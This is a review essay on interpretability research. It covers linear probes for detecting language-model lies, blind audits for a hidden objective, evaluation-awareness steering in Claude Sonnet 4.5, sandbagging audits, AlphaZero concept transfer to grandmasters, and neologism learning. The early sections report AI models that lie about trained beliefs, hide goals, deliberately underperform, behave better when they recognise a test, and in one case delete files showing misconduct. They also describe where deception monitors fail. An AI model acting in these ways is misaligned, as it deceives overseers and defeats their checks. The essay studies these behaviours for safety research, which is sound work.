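1. Researchers give a model short factual statements, some after an instruction to be honest and some after an instruction to deceive. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
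2. To judge a new answer, they average the classifier's score over all the tokens in the answer.
3. They set the cut-off so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers raise an alarm.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on deception that nobody had directly asked for. In one scenario, a model acting as a stock trader can use inside information and then hide this from its boss. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the cut-off using scores for single tokens instead of averages for whole answers. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in a roleplaying test.

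How far anyone can trust an alarm also depends on how rare deception is. If p is the share of answers that are deceptive, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. With t = 0.732 and f = 0.01, the share of alarms that are real is 0.000732 / (0.000732 + 0.00999), or about 7%. Raising t to 0.96 would increase this only to about 9%, while lowering f to 0.001 instead would increase it to about 42%. A probe like this can help people choose which answers to examine, but an alarm is weak evidence that the model lied.

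### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they changed what led the models to lie. They first tested the probe and three other detectors on 31 open models, which answered trivia questions after prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. One detector reads the model's activation at its yes or no when it is asked "did you lie?" after each answer. Another looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to say yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The last is a separate language model that reads the conversation, including the model's written reasoning. All four tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging.

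The researchers then trained 13 models to lie about a hidden belief or habit. One of them treated every user as a woman. It used feminine word forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but said no when asked whether it knew the user's gender. Its written reasoning included both the belief and the plan to deny it, so the researchers had good reason to call the denial a lie.

The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 0.5.

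| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The language model that read the reasoning still scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers merely prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, the original probe still scored 0.5, so it doesn't detect this sort of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training weakened the signal it relies on.

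One remedy might be to build separate probes for different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of their training prompts explained 70.6% of the differences in performance. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. The best single probe improved AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Using the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes with hindsight. A matched probe also helps only if people know what kind of deception to expect. When Cooney and colleagues trained a general probe on more varied prompts, its median accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

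### An audit for a hidden objective

A model could also pursue a hidden goal without obviously lying in any one answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a blind test by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic of whether investigators could find such a goal. They trained a version of Claude to aim for high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They taught it that these graders had 52 biases, all invented, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate even when it didn't suit the dish. They then trained it to hide this objective when asked about it.

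The model's objective seems to have been more than a list of memorised habits. Cooney and colleagues note that the model also exploited biases left out of that part of its training, and they consider this some of the best evidence that a test model has the goal its makers intended.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and failed despite a lot of effort. Some investigators used sparse autoencoders to find features related to the objective, which were active even when the model responded to harmless questions. Others had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it sometimes revealed the objective.

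The audit supports the claim that talking to a model is not enough. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had training data as well as the model, and some of their methods didn't involve activations at all. It also involved only one model, which did have something to hide. In a later blind audit, Anthropic mixed three models it had trained to sabotage its own work with two harmless ones, so an auditor could also wrongly accuse a harmless model.

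### When a model recognises a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, perhaps even when it didn't say so.

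They looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this recognition. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, such as a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on these scenarios during training. Others came from pairs of sentences. The researchers subtracted the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

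Steering against any of these directions made the model mention tests much less often. Steering against some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of the scenarios, while steering against ten random features never did. In one case, the model normally refused to delete files that showed misconduct, without mentioning a test, but deleted them after steering. This suggests that recognising a test can affect what the model does even when it doesn't mention the test, although the steering may also have damaged its reasoning.

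Recognising tests explains only part of the good behaviour. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. In a separate set of scenarios about financial crime, steering caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

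In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) calls this a model of useful interpretability research. He stresses that subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts was enough, and that attempts at complete reverse engineering had contributed nothing. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature also had strong effects in Anthropic's longer tests, so the more elaborate tools had some use.

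The problem has grown since then. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest, but a detector that works on activations recorded during tests may work less well on those from real use.

### Finding examples of real deception

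Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle is a lack of examples. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and to do that they need to know what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

Some behaviour misleads people without aiming to. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. A detector could be right not to flag such a model, but a test that counts every wrong answer as deception would treat this as the detector's error.

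Roleplay causes a similar problem. In one scenario from MASK, a popular test of honesty, the model plays a guard at a secret facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said there hadn't been one, but it also described the guard's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

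A prompt may also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief, Gemini was being honest when it said it was Qwen.

One way around these problems is to use only cases in which the model writes down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this gives sound labels for current models. But a detector that does well on such cases might recognise only deception that the model has put into words, and future models may be able to deceive without writing down their intention.

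Another approach is to train a model to hold a secret belief and lie about it, but then researchers have to check that it really holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models held their intended beliefs in most of the seven families of open test models they examined. One model trained to believe that its user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The checks are also circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected.

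Smith and colleagues don't think the task is hopeless. They see more promise in studying models that take actions, since a model's actions can contradict its statements.

### What a detector could establish

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from producing a lie detector that could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for instance that there is at least a 95% chance that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. But they find it plausible that a detector could be one useful tool among many in an investigation.

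Nanda has similar doubts. He thinks the field focused too narrowly on making certain that a model contains no deception. That would require a complete account of the model, and his team at Google DeepMind thinks interpretability is weak at producing complete or precise accounts.

The team would rather investigate single incidents. Suppose a model adds a security flaw to the code that monitors it. The model may have been scheming or just confused, and developers should respond very differently in the two cases. Interpretability could help determine which it was, because the evidence only has to support a claim about one event.

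### Whether a detector has to share our concept of deception

A deception probe is trained on examples that people have labelled, so it depends on the model's activations separating cases roughly as people do. But a model's categories can differ from people's. The Othello model, for example, represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. A model might likewise have separate categories for keeping a secret, playing a part and following an instruction to say something false, but no single category for deception. The original probe's failure on the secret about gender is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

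Deception might not have a consistent internal signal for interpretability to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice the habit and plan for it, but the program may have no part that represents discovered attacks. Each one may just result from its search for good moves. Deception could likewise be a clear pattern in a model's behavior with no common internal cause.

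People who want a detector can answer that it needs only a reliable signal, which doesn't have to correspond to a concept of deception in the model. Interrogators look for stress, even though stress isn't lying and some liars stay calm. Under the weak hope, a detector would only need to respond to misbehaviour in general.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators had to find out which of several models were deliberately underperforming. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores for only one model, Cedar, which was one of the underperforming models. But when Cedar played noughts and crosses, its scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. The scores helped the investigators decide which model to look at, even though the probes weren't measuring deception in each move.

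The same approach failed on another underperforming model, Oak. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes only pick up correlations. If researchers don't know why a signal correlates with deception, they can't predict when the correlation will stop holding. They could compensate by testing the detector on many different kinds of deception, but that is hard because of the shortage of examples that Smith and colleagues describe. Knowing which concept the signal stands for would give them another reason to expect it to work in new cases.

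A signal can also be good enough to detect deception without offering a way to control it, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found. This is less of a problem for the view that interpretability should detect deception than for the vocabulary view, since Hewitt and colleagues want words that people can also use to change what a model does.

In the Sonnet 4.5 study, researchers changed the model's behaviour without settling what its concepts were. They steered against features labelled, for example, "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God", none of which quite describes a safety test. They could still find out how the model would act without these features, but the exact concepts would matter if the model had misbehaved in real use and someone wanted to know whether its earlier good behaviour had been deceptive. A model that behaves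 well because it knows its developers are watching may be hiding something from them, whereas one that thinks the whole situation is a story may not be.

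## Whether models hold concepts that people lack, and whether people can learn them

Unfamiliar concepts are easier to look for in chess than in deception, because researchers can learn much of what people know about chess from recorded games and can test a strange idea by playing on from the position. The most direct evidence for concepts in M−H, and for people's ability to learn them, comes from experiments on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

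### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have copied any human concept it contains. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human concepts. They took concepts from the functions that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to score things like king safety and material (the total value of a side's pieces), and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

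Many of the probes did badly at first but did well after about 32,000 training steps. The concepts appeared in a sensible order, with AlphaZero's evaluations depending on material early on and on mobility and king safety later. Its piece values ended up close to the ones beginners learn. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared games from different stages of training before he saw these results and described the concepts appearing in much the same order.

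This supports the convergence view, since a system with no human data arrived at human concepts, but the match was imperfect. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. Among its largest errors, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 positions where the probe favoured White too much. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network seems to account for them already. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats better at first and then worse. Olah's conjecture that concepts become clearer and then more alien predicts this pattern, but AlphaZero may simply have improved on Stockfish's crude measure.

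Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave it less than 8%. What the system learns can therefore vary between separately trained copies.

Most probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't test for. McGrath and colleagues split the later activations into parts without using human labels, and couldn't explain most of them. They ended by asking whether people could go further and "learn something new" from the network.

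### From a line of play to a concept vector

Several of the same researchers then searched AlphaZero for concepts nobody had named and taught some of them to grandmasters (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction.

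Nobody could collect examples of an unknown concept, as TCAV requires, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, or lines, and its network evaluates the positions they lead to. The researchers paired the line AlphaZero preferred with lines it had explored and judged clearly worse. They assumed that some concept, such as active pieces, explained the preference and would be stronger along the preferred line. They then looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

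minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a worse line. The concept must score at least as high in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step, and v should use as few of the network's activation values as possible. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would solve the problem as written, so a useful version has to require a positive difference, for example at least 1.

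Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Subtracting the worse line's activation from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after two. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both differences, and no vector whose absolute values have a smaller sum does. It uses only the first number, which was higher in the preferred line after both moves.

The researchers first tried the method on themes people had already named, such as putting a knight on a strong outpost. In layer 19, the vectors for a standard set of strategic themes met the condition in 92% of new cases. Strengthening a vector also helped AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on its theme. Reverse engineers ask for this kind of causal test, but it covered only familiar themes, not the new concepts.

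To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training chose different moves. Anything that explained the difference was something AlphaZero had learned late. But layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and each search for a concept vector imposes far fewer conditions, so some vector will separate almost any two lines of play. The researchers therefore needed a way to discard vectors that did so only by chance.

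### Teaching a weaker copy

They reasoned that a real concept should be teachable. For each vector, they looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

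Training moved the student's probability for each move closer to the teacher's by reducing this quantity, summed over all legal moves m:

KL = Σ p(m) ln[p(m)/q(m)]

The teacher gives move m probability p(m), and the student gives it q(m). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p(m) ln(p(m)/q(m)) over all moves, measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. If the teacher gives two moves 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when their probabilities are the same.

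Because a strong teacher can improve a weak student with almost any lesson, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. In the examples they published, students learned a concept faster from that concept's prototypes than from random positions. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A vector that separated two lines of play by luck is unlikely to pass this test, because its prototypes would have nothing in common for a student to learn. But the students were versions of AlphaZero with the same design, so passing the test doesn't show that a person could learn the concept. OpenAI's teacher and student networks, which used llamas and motorcycles to stand for "dog", showed that one machine can teach another in a way no person could follow.

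### How the researchers measured novelty

Schut and colleagues also wanted evidence that the concepts were new to people. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions among them. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

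| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more directions in layer 19 than human games did. The raw inputs had almost the same rank, so more varied positions are unlikely to explain the difference. The network seems to represent something in AlphaZero's games that is missing from the human ones.

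The 412 extra directions may not be 412 concepts, and perhaps none of them is a concept. A direction that hardly matters adds as much to the rank as an important one. Human games might also have directions that AlphaZero's games lack. Both sets of games went through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison is between AlphaZero's representations of two sets of positions, not between its representations and a grandmaster's.

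To judge individual concepts, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from k directions found in human games, and again from k directions found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. A concept passed if its score was positive for every k tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

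The novelty filter accepts any positive score, so a concept can pass even if human directions reproduce it almost as well as AlphaZero's do. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have given AlphaZero's directions an advantage.

### The test with four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in the 2023 version by Schut and colleagues. The researchers reported the scores anonymously. Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players, in three phases:

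1. The player spent two hours on 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, choosing a move and writing down the reasoning.
2. The player spent an hour studying the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves and the main lines from its search.
3. The player spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

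| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| All | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) |

All four players improved. After the teaching, players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. (The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits the 7 out of 16 implied by the 2023 version. With 15 puzzles, the gain would be 9 points.)

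The average gain was 11/13, or 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, the published counts don't allow such a small error. Players can only gain or lose whole puzzles. The least scattered changes that fit the totals are five concepts up by 2, three up by 1, three level and two down by 1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so

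standard deviation = √[(25 − 13 × 0.846²)/12] ≈ 1.14

standard error = 1.14/√13 ≈ 0.32

The average is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A gain that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Even this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and want a larger study.

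### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre, while AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5.

If Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White then has the position the grandmaster wanted, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

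Whether a later sacrifice works depends on that pawn. In one line from the search, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's knight then moves to g4, which opens a bishop's path to the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. White still stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7.

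Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think the new element is the combination, in which a queen is sacrificed for long-term pressure that depends on a small pawn move provoked earlier. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move to g5 "clever", but in the quoted comments explained its value with more familiar ideas, such as White using the pawn on h6 as a target when advancing its own pawns. Those comments don't mention the queen sacrifice.

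Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and plans to advance a pawn in front of White's own king, which goes against the usual principles. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". The researchers acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They also checked which known concepts tended to occur with this one, and the strongest links were to "space" and "recapture", which any serious player understands.

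In the two puzzles the grandmaster solved afterwards, one bishop move forced a rook onto a passive square and another stopped a pawn advance. A strong player could find either move for ordinary reasons, so the evidence that all four moves belong to one concept comes mostly from the vector and from what the weaker copy of AlphaZero learned.

Another concept shows how teaching could fail. One player solved a puzzle for it in the first phase but missed one in the last. In the missed puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space even though Black had more material. The player considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed. The player knew about space, material and badly placed rooks, but weighed them differently from AlphaZero.

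Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" for both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge, and this distinction affects what their study shows about M−H. Their examples mostly fit the second description. AlphaZero seems to differ from human players in when it applies familiar ideas, and a player can learn to apply them as it does without acquiring a new idea.

### Other explanations for the improvement

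The grandmasters had no control group, unlike the machine students. A control group could have spent the teaching hour on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If it had improved just as much, the grandmasters who were taught the concepts would probably have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than those particular concepts.

Priming could have caused this. The researchers had picked puzzles that a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong, so the answer was often a quiet or surprising move. A player who has seen a dozen such answers may start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that elite players search for non-obvious ideas anyway. Luck could also have contributed. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases at random, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones would change the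 result.

Agreement with AlphaZero isn't always a sign of better understanding. In an endgame described by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forces a draw. One grandmaster objected that Black could play on without risk and give a human opponent the chance to go wrong, and called it "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero's training doesn't reward one drawing move over another. Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero could also underestimate learning, since players in the last phase often mentioned its move in their notes and then chose something else.

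*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a paper about models that teach people how the models work, suggests a more direct test. A person who has learned "superhuman chess concept 23" should be able to predict which new positions the machine would find it in. A general taste for surprising moves wouldn't help much with these predictions.

The claim of novelty has a similar weakness, because the researchers compared AlphaZero with the games people have played, not with everything people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent under time pressure. The four players also solved a quarter of the first set of puzzles before any teaching.

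Some of AlphaZero's moves may also depend more on calculation than on any concept. In one puzzle it keeps the queens on the board even though Black seems to have a dangerous attack, because its search has found a tactical defence. The grandmaster said the attack would have worried them. Teaching can't give a person AlphaZero's ability to calculate, so a good player might be right to choose a safer move.

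Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games belong to Google DeepMind. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and comes with public code. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the AlphaZero study covered only standard chess, not Chess960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. A different chess network plays standard chess at a rating of 2750 but falls to near amateur level in Chess960, so apparent understanding can depend heavily on familiar positions.

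It is also uncertain how far the result applies to weaker players. The four grandmasters learned from lines recommended by a chess program, and *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that such lines are often too hard for most players to follow, especially non-experts.

Later papers sometimes describe the study more confidently than this evidence allows. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for instance, credits it with "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans". The grandmasters in the study probably learned something from AlphaZero in a few hours, but it is less certain that what they learned was specific to the machine.

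### Learning without words

The study supports two parts of the vocabulary argument, that a machine's way of dividing up a subject can differ from people's in useful ways and that people can learn some of the difference. It does not directly support the claim that people need new words to do so. Schut and colleagues taught with positions and moves, and say they bypassed the need for a common language. Go players also improved after AlphaGo's matches, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, without anyone first naming its ideas.

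Chess may be unusually well suited to teaching without words, because a move is short and precise and chess players are used to learning from puzzles. Nobody has an equally compact way to show what a language model treats as a good answer. Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new language. They add that a truly novel concept may need a new term, because existing words bias a description towards existing ideas.

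The players also finished the experiment with no way to refer to what they had learned. They couldn't ask AlphaZero for another example of the bishop concept, or warn a student not to overuse it. Hewitt and colleagues expect new words to make such requests and warnings possible, but the experiment didn't test this.

Research on chess explanations suggests that a concept's name alone would be of limited use. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave two language models different kinds of help with 100 chess puzzles. A partial tree of recommended moves, which covered only the opponent's three best replies at each turn, usually helped most. An English description of the strategy also helped, but lost some detail. A list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", usually made little difference. A player told to look for a fork still has to find the right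 one, and a player told to look for AlphaZero's concept would face the same problem.

It is also unclear whether ordinary chess language has reached its limit. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why one move was better than another. The models had to express each reason as a motif, a short program that checks whether something is true of a position. The researchers then tested the motifs on new positions, including near misses that looked similar but lacked the advantage. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of both the original positions and the near misses, so it could not explain why one move was better.

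A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of positions (good ones, bad ones and near misses). Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly. It reached 29.6% when it could choose from a library of motifs that it had proposed and the researchers' program had tested on 200,000 positions. Choosing the best motif from any of eight models with hindsight raised the score to 66%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from picking the wrong familiar idea rather than from lacking a word for the right one. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the tested libraries about 60% of the time, though the margin of error includes 50%.

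Press and Golubev tested whether a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's reasoning. But researchers could also use near misses to study AlphaZero's concepts. They could describe the bishop concept as well as they can in existing chess terms, then check whether the description distinguishes the concept's prototypes from similar positions that lack it. If the description worked, players could use it and would need a new word only as shorthand. If every description failed, but grandmasters could sort the positions correctly after studying examples, they would have learned a concept they could recognise but not explain.

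## Whether a new word can carry a concept into a language model

Researchers can test whether a new word carries a concept into a language model because language models read text. The grandmasters couldn't have asked AlphaZero, which doesn't read text, for another example of the bishop concept even if someone had named it. Hewitt and colleagues tried three new words in their position paper and about fifteen more in a second study in October 2025. They call the method neologism learning.

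### Training one embedding

Neologism learning adds one row to the table where a language model looks up its token embeddings, and trains only that row. It has four steps:

1. Add a token that isn't in the vocabulary, such as "~short". Its embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's embedding, usually a word that has nothing to do with the concept.
2. Put the new word into ordinary prompts, for example "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer."
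3. Pair each prompt with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't. In the October study, the rejected answer was typical of what the model writes anyway.
4. Freeze every other number in the model. Then adjust the new embedding in many small steps that make the chosen answers more probable compared with the rejected ones.

Instead of defining the new word for the model, the researchers rely on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea from linguistics that a word gets its meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Since the rest of the model stays frozen, it processes any prompt without the new word exactly as before.

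### What the training rewards

The training needs a number, the loss, that falls as the embedding improves. Take a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Let p₀ be the probability the model gave an answer before training, and p the probability it gives now. Two quantities measure how far training has moved each answer:

a = ln p(y⁺|x) − ln p₀(y⁺|x)

b = ln p(y⁻|x) − ln p₀(y⁻|x)

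The loss is then

L = −ln σ(β(a − b)) − ln σ(βa)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (0.2 in the position paper) controls how quickly each term levels off.

The first term comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train models on pairs of answers. It falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The second term falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was at the start of training. Adding this second term to the first gives a variant called APO-up.

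At the start, a and b are both zero, so each term is ln 2 and the loss is 1.39. Suppose training raises a to 5 and lowers b to −5, so that the chosen answer becomes about 150 times more probable and the rejected one about 150 times less. The first term is now 0.13 and the second 0.31, for a total of 0.44. Suppose instead that both answers become less probable, with a = −5 and b = −15. The difference between them is still 10, so the first term is again 0.13, but the second rises to 1.31. The total is then 1.44, which is worse than at the start.

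This happened in practice. In early experiments with the first term alone, Hewitt and colleagues found that both kinds of answer were becoming less probable and that the model's text was degenerating. The second term made training much more stable. (Both of their papers print a plus sign where the formula above subtracts the starting probabilities in the first term. Their explanation of the loss fits the minus. The starting probabilities are constants, so the sign affects how heavily each example counts but not the direction in which it pushes the embedding.)

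### Soft prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors

The method is most similar to soft prompting, which also trains input embeddings while the model stays frozen. A soft prompt goes in front of every input and doesn't have to mean anything to people, whereas users can put a new word anywhere among other words. The mathematics is almost the same, so whether the result counts as a word depends on how it behaves in new sentences.

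Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the model then behaves in the new way whatever the prompt. It also trains far more numbers than adding a new word does. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* compares the two methods on the open model Mistral 7B, where a new word had 4,096 numbers to train and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, had about 3.4 million.

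Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it writes. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes two common failures of this method, answers that leave out the concept and answers that ignore the user's instruction. A new word goes in the prompt instead, but the difference is not fundamental. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes neologism learning as either fine-tuning or steering, and adds that "they're really the same family of things".

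*We're talking past our models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares new words with steering vectors on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. It makes steering vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then trains a new word on the model's answers under each vector. At a given level of coherence, the words mostly produced at least as much of the trait as the vectors did. At one strength, an AI judge scored the answers from the "evil" vector 93 out of 100 for evil, but some of them made little sense. Answers from the word trained on steered answers scored 80 and were more coherent.

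The model's account of that word suggested dread more than evil. To check this, an unsteered model was asked for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". These lay about as far along the "evil" direction as the steered answers had, but the judge scored them below 19 for evil. The vector had apparently picked up more than its label suggested. One commenter thought the original "evil" examples sounded like a drama student playing a villain, which would mean the mismatch came from the examples and not from a strange machine concept. In either case, the new word helped show that the label was too simple.

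A single embedding can also hold much more than a concept. *Concept Tokens* (2026), which trains new embeddings on definitions, describes earlier research in which one trained input vector made a frozen model reproduce a whole text. So a new embedding that changes a model's answers may be working as a word, or it may be a compressed instruction that works in only one kind of sentence.

### Length, variety and a good answer

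The three words in the position paper were for Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The first replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". To make the chosen answers, Hewitt and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, revise each answer, telling it how many words to add or cut. The rejected answer was Gemini's first attempt. In the tests, Gemma never reached the requested length when the prompt used "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word.

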